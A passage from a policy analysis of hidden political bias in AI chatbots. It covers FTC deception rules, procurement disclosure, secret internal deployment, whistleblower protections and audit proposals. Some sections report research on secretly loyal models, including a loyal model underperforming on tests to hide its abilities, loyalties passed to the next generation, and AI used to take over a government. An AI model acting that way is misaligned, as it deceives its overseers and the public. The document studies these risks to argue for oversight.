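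ICLE would mostly prefer to leave the problem to the market, which works best for bias that people can see, as in ICLE's example of Google. But customers can't leave a chatbot because of a bias they don't know about, which is also why consumer law deals with other hidden defects. R Street's worry is strongest where the FTC would rely on an implied promise, because officials would then be judging answers.

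### What vendors must tell federal agencies

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. The three groups concede that Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for models that agencies buy, since a government can generally choose what speech to adopt as its own. Under the order's two principles, language models in federal use should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and should be ideologically neutral. Contracts must include these principles, and if an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated them, the vendor pays to remove the system.

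In December 2025 the White House's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in a memorandum called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. As a minimum, an agency should get four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for the people who will use the product
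- a way for those people to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more information when it needs to, including system prompts, the results of tests for bias, what the developer did in training that affects the model's factual accuracy, and any changes that another company made before reselling the product.

The minimum would do little to expose hidden political bias. A vendor that had told its raters to dwell on job losses could supply all four items without mentioning that instruction. The longer list is more useful, particularly the questions about training and resellers, because to hide the bias a vendor would have to lie to a customer that could cancel the contract. But the public may never see the answers, and a vendor could give the government a neutral system prompt and use a different one in its public app.

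### Pressure from the regulator

A company can also bias its chatbot to please the government. Trump's order lists "critical race theory", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its examples of ideology. A vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model handle these subjects cautiously, and because maintaining separate models is expensive, it may give everyone the same one. If it doesn't disclose this, the model has a hidden political bias that reflects the government's preferences instead of the owner's.

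The three groups warn that a later administration could use the same power against answers about climate science, vaccines or American history. They also expect vague terms to make companies overly cautious, since a company that can't tell what is illegal will avoid anything that might be. Chinese developers have a similar reason to block too much, but China forbids certain answers, while the FTC would permit any lean that a company disclosed prominently.

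Moriarty gives a reason to doubt that the FTC would apply its theory evenly. Ferguson earlier dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, saying the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is secret, but several states have since accused Snap of advertising My AI as safe for children when it gave them advice on hiding alcohol and drugs. Their claim is simply that the product didn't match its description. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it is hard to see why the FTC should enforce a promise of safety less readily than an implied promise of political neutrality.

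The proposal can have an effect even if it never becomes final. Comments closed on 31 July, and by early December there was no sign that the FTC had adopted or withdrawn it. Meanwhile, law firms have been advising companies to act on it. BCLP tells clients to review their AI tools and disclosures carefully, and Steptoe suggests that they document their decisions about steering. Those records would be useful evidence in any later investigation. A cautious company might also change how its AI answers questions about race or gender, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had corrected a bias or added one.

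The FTC's theory would cover that second kind of change. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC's examples of steering include altering a model's answers because of political pressure. By that standard, a company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to suit the Trump administration while still advertising objective answers would be deceiving its users. But the FTC would have to bring the case, and its chairman has said the final policy should advance the president's goals for AI.

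## AI developed in secret

The FTC's theory depends on what a company tells its customers. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, it makes no promise to customers about that model, and outsiders can't test the model's answers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this practice, *internal deployment*, as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

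Leading models usually start out secret, because developers use them internally before selling them. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best systems internal, in some cases for as long as they use them. A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more to its developer if kept private than if sold. Companies need revenue to pay for computing power, which gives them a reason to release models, but they don't have to sell their best one.

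### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed disclosure rules with Dean Ball in 2024, made a broader argument in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the decade ends.

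Kokotajlo guessed that companies were already announcing new capabilities three to nine months after first achieving them. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep their system secret for longer, while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut them down.

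A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects even power-hungry leaders to tell the president about the project, because a president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who was already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor and could help suppress or discredit the story.

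Most of the essay is about AI that escapes human control, but one of its examples is close to hidden political bias. Kokotajlo imagines a model whose research reaches a conclusion that is politically very inconvenient for the people in charge. They could accept the conclusion or retrain the model until it no longer appeared in the model's output. If they retrained it secretly, they would have planted a hidden political bias, and only a few colleagues would have had a chance to object.

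He also thinks that well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their position. For example, they might fear being tried for reckless decisions they made during development, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. In the extreme case, they could use it to take over the government, though that would require far more capable AI than slanting a chatbot's answers does.

Companies have since been open about some unreleased models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the public about its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but said it would not release it because of safety concerns. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's prediction, which is about AGI. People who know that a model exists also still can't tell whether it has a political lean.

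### Why leaders are the main suspects

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk of planting a secret loyalty, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. A chief executive can give orders to staff, direct computing power to a favoured project, and demand unmonitored access to the best models on the grounds that it speeds up work.

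According to an April 2025 paper, it would then have been very difficult to make a prominent AI system secretly loyal, because the training took so much technical work. The paper predicts that automation will remove this obstacle. An executive with exclusive access to AI systems that do this work could order them to build in the loyalty. Once one generation of models was loyal, it could make the next generation loyal too, and a loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

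This argument concerns opportunity and is not evidence that any leader has done it. There are also far more junior insiders than leaders, but a junior employee has to get past colleagues whom a leader can instruct or replace. The claim therefore seems right for a company that has automated most of its research, and less certain for one where hundreds of people still work on each model.

### Released later, or never

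If the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot trains the next version in secret, biases it against the tax and then releases it, outsiders will have missed its development but can still question the released version.

Now suppose the finance ministry has built its own model to forecast how much the tax would raise. A senior official who opposes the tax has engineers tune the model to assume that many rich people will leave the country. (An official who supported the tax could have them tune it to assume that nobody will.) Voters never use the model and see only a forecast with the ministry's name on it.

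| Check | Built in secret, then released | Never released |
|---|---|---|
| Matched political questions | Possible from the day of release | Impossible for outsiders |
| Monitoring for sudden changes | Only against the previous version at first | Impossible for outsiders |
| Published training goals | Useful if the company publishes them with the model | Usually no public goal to compare with |
| Search of the training data | Possible later, if the company kept the files and shares them | Only by auditors the organisation lets in |
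| Witnesses | Few at first, then many users and testers | Few throughout |

When a released chatbot gives millions of people slanted answers about a tax, testers have plenty of material to examine, even if its owner built it in secret. They can still miss a bias, though. In Lamerton and Roger's study, black-box auditors found none of the narrow loyalties until they knew the politician's name. A company could also sell an even-handed version and keep a biased one for itself.

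Outsiders can check only what the ministry's model helped to produce. Economists could compare the official forecast with their own, but a difference would be weak evidence of bias because economists disagree about how many rich people would leave. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the ministry had to run its forecast on two companies' models as well as its own, a large gap between the results would at least make someone inside the ministry ask why they differed.

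### Five witnesses

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could reveal a bias. If five people know about it and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

If each person who knows about a hidden bias independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and 98% with 200. In the earlier example, the bias was worth $10 million to the chatbot's owner and exposure would cost $40 million. With five witnesses, the expected cost of exposure is about $4 million, less than the bias is worth, so the owner would go ahead. To deter the owner, exposure would have to cost more than $100 million, or each witness would have to be nearly three times as likely to talk (5.6% instead of 2%).

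Automating research further reduces the number of witnesses. When people do the work, those who write the sample answers, instruct the raters, start the training run or read the test results might wonder why so many examples concern a wealth tax. If AI agents replaced 45 out of 50 such people, the chance of exposure would fall from 64% to 10%. If the only person left were the executive who ordered the bias, it would be close to zero, because the executive would have no reason to confess.

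AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but people still direct much of the work, so some human witnesses remain. AI agents could also become witnesses. Forethought wants AI systems used for research to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and Kokotajlo asks whether a model should alert the public or the government if its developers become corrupt. But the leaders under suspicion would decide how to train those agents. A thousand copies of one model also wouldn't be independent witnesses, because if one copy would stay silent, the others probably would too.

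### Whether secrets leak anyway

Big secrets at technology companies do get out. In 2018, staff exposed Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine for China. Many of their colleagues protested, and Google later dropped the project. The case closely resembles hidden political bias because Dragonfly would have kept political information from its users.

AI workers have also spoken up more recently. In September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned managers that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. These people feared catastrophe, though, and an employee might not take the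 same risk to report a slanted answer about tax.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a well-kept secret. It employed more than 100,000 people, but most of them didn't know what they were making, so far fewer could have revealed its purpose. Kokotajlo notes that the project was hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. A secret can therefore leak to a hostile government without reaching the project's overseers. A foreign government that discovered a bias in the finance ministry's model might exploit it rather than tell voters.

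Neither case gives a reliable estimate of how often secrets leak. People know about Dragonfly because it leaked, and nobody can count the projects that stayed secret. The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, when workers had unusually strong reasons to keep quiet. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than Dragonfly did. Planting a political bias could take fewer still, because it might require only a few hundred training examples rather than a whole search engine. The argument that secrets leak is convincing for large projects, but the possibility of a leak offers little protection against a small team, especially if the leak has to come before a vote.

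### What whistleblower laws protect in late 2026

Speaking up can be expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Legal protection reduces the risk of speaking up, so it should make each witness more likely to talk. If it raised each witness's chance of talking from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one of five witnesses would talk would rise from 10% to 23%.

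California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, so a bias that swung a referendum wouldn't qualify.

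California's general whistleblower law is more promising. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. If the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot had advertised it as having "no agenda", an employee who sent the FTC the instructions given to raters could argue that they were reporting false advertising. That argument would be much weaker for a model with no customers, because it's hard to say which law the company broke.

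Both laws leave out people who could be important witnesses. Many raters are contractors, and LawAI notes that California protects only employees. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53 while amending it. The text of the act on FindLaw protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues, but it doesn't mention journalists. If a punished employee shows in court that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a large AI company, though the employee can also sue for damages.

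**The European Union.** The European Commission has a confidential channel for reports about AI companies. According to AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, the channel is open to employees, contractors and suppliers, who can report possible breaches of the AI Act or other activities that endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A secretly biased chatbot could plausibly fit that description.

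Employees who can send a report may still not be protected from retaliation. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The Commission began enforcing the Act the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An employee who reported a political bias would still have to connect it to a breach of the Act or to another area the law covers. Some reports about consumer protection already qualified for protection before August, so a false claim of neutrality may be the easiest thing to report in Europe too. According to AIWI, the protection applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, which excludes most staff at the American companies' headquarters.

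**US federal bills.** Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and cover contractors.

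Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's act. Even if the act passes, an employee would struggle to describe a slant against a wealth tax as a danger to public safety. A model secretly loyal to a foreign government would be a much clearer case, because it could threaten national security.

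A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, which might include California's protections, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity is less useful in a team of five than in a company of thousands, because the team's leader could probably guess who made the report.

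Lawmakers might close the gap by extending the approach of SB 53, which bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who reports such a statement is therefore reporting a violation of law. If companies also had to publish their political training goals truthfully, an employee who revealed a secret instruction about the wealth tax would have the same protection. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, though whether it would help depends on what they had to disclose.

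### Letting more people see inside

Kokotajlo's remedy is to make secret development impossible without breaking a public promise. He wants chief executives to state that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Once a company's models reached certain scores, it would have to:

- publish the best results of its internal models
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally
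- publish a *safety case*, a document explaining why it thinks its models don't endanger the public, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without checking their posts first

Giving researchers access would do the most to expose a political bias. They could put matched questions to a model that the public can't use, and 10,000 researchers would ask a much wider range of questions than one contracted auditor. A safety case would help less, since a company could show that its model is safe without mentioning the model's political leanings.

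Stix and colleagues propose a more limited kind of disclosure. Before a company starts using an advanced system internally, it would describe the system's abilities, tests and safeguards to selected people, such as cleared staff and government agencies. California has chosen a similar approach. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of internally used models, and developers instead give the state confidential summaries. This kind of disclosure informs a few more people without revealing much to competitors. It would do little good if the officials who read the summaries shared the company's political aims, and none if the government had built the biased model itself.

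Companies could also let auditors work inside them. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing AI development but didn't announce similar commitments. On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent external auditors and a committee to review their findings. California also passed laws that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

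Having auditors present during training is probably the best way to catch a bias in a model that nobody outside the developer will ever use. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An auditor looking for cyberattack risks may also never examine files about political topics such as taxes.

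The accord is voluntary, too. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies use them internally.

Government review can itself be secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House didn't plan to publish its rules for vetting leading models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), models under review would reportedly stay in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed logs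 of who used them and limits on access for their developers' employees. The logs could help a later investigation, but limiting employees' access would leave fewer potential witnesses.

AI 2040, a plan from 2026, goes much further than any of these. As part of an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, it would make nearly all AI research public immediately, including the code, experiments and training runs. American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training. Companies would keep model weights and some data secret. The plan favours publication over government audits partly because auditors might be too busy to notice a political bias in a company's models, or might share that bias.

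The plan's public record would make a hidden bias much harder to plant during training, because anyone could follow it. But the plan would keep some datasets in a store that no human could read directly, and these could include a few hundred slanted examples. The record would also cover research centres, while consumer chatbots would run in separate data centres, so readers could miss a sentence that someone added to an app's system prompt. The plan's biggest drawback is that it needs a deal between two rival governments, whereas a company could let in an auditor within a month or two.

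### What disclosure would give away

Companies and governments have serious reasons for secrecy. A rival could copy a published method, and a terrorist with a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race to build AGI and reward whoever cut corners on safety.

Kokotajlo changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what American companies are doing through spying and hacking, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, so publishing a safety case would tell it little that was new or would help it go faster. He would still keep the weights secret. He accepts that bad actors would find out some things sooner, but thinks project leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the harm this would do.

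His reply works better for governments than for companies. An American startup doesn't have spies like the Soviet Union's, so it could learn a lot from a public list of what its competitors' best internal models can do. Even without technical details, the list would show which lines of research were worth funding. Giving 10,000 researchers access also creates some risk of misuse, which monitoring would reduce but not remove. AI 2040 very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of advances in AI algorithms would leak under its preferred plan, compared with 14% under its strictest security option.

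Most of these drawbacks come from revealing how to build a powerful model, and outsiders can find a political bias without knowing that. They need the political parts of the training goals, the instructions to raters on contested subjects, and the system prompt, none of which would help a rival or a terrorist much. A company could publish that material and keep its algorithms secret, although outsiders would still need an auditor or an employee to confirm that nothing was missing.
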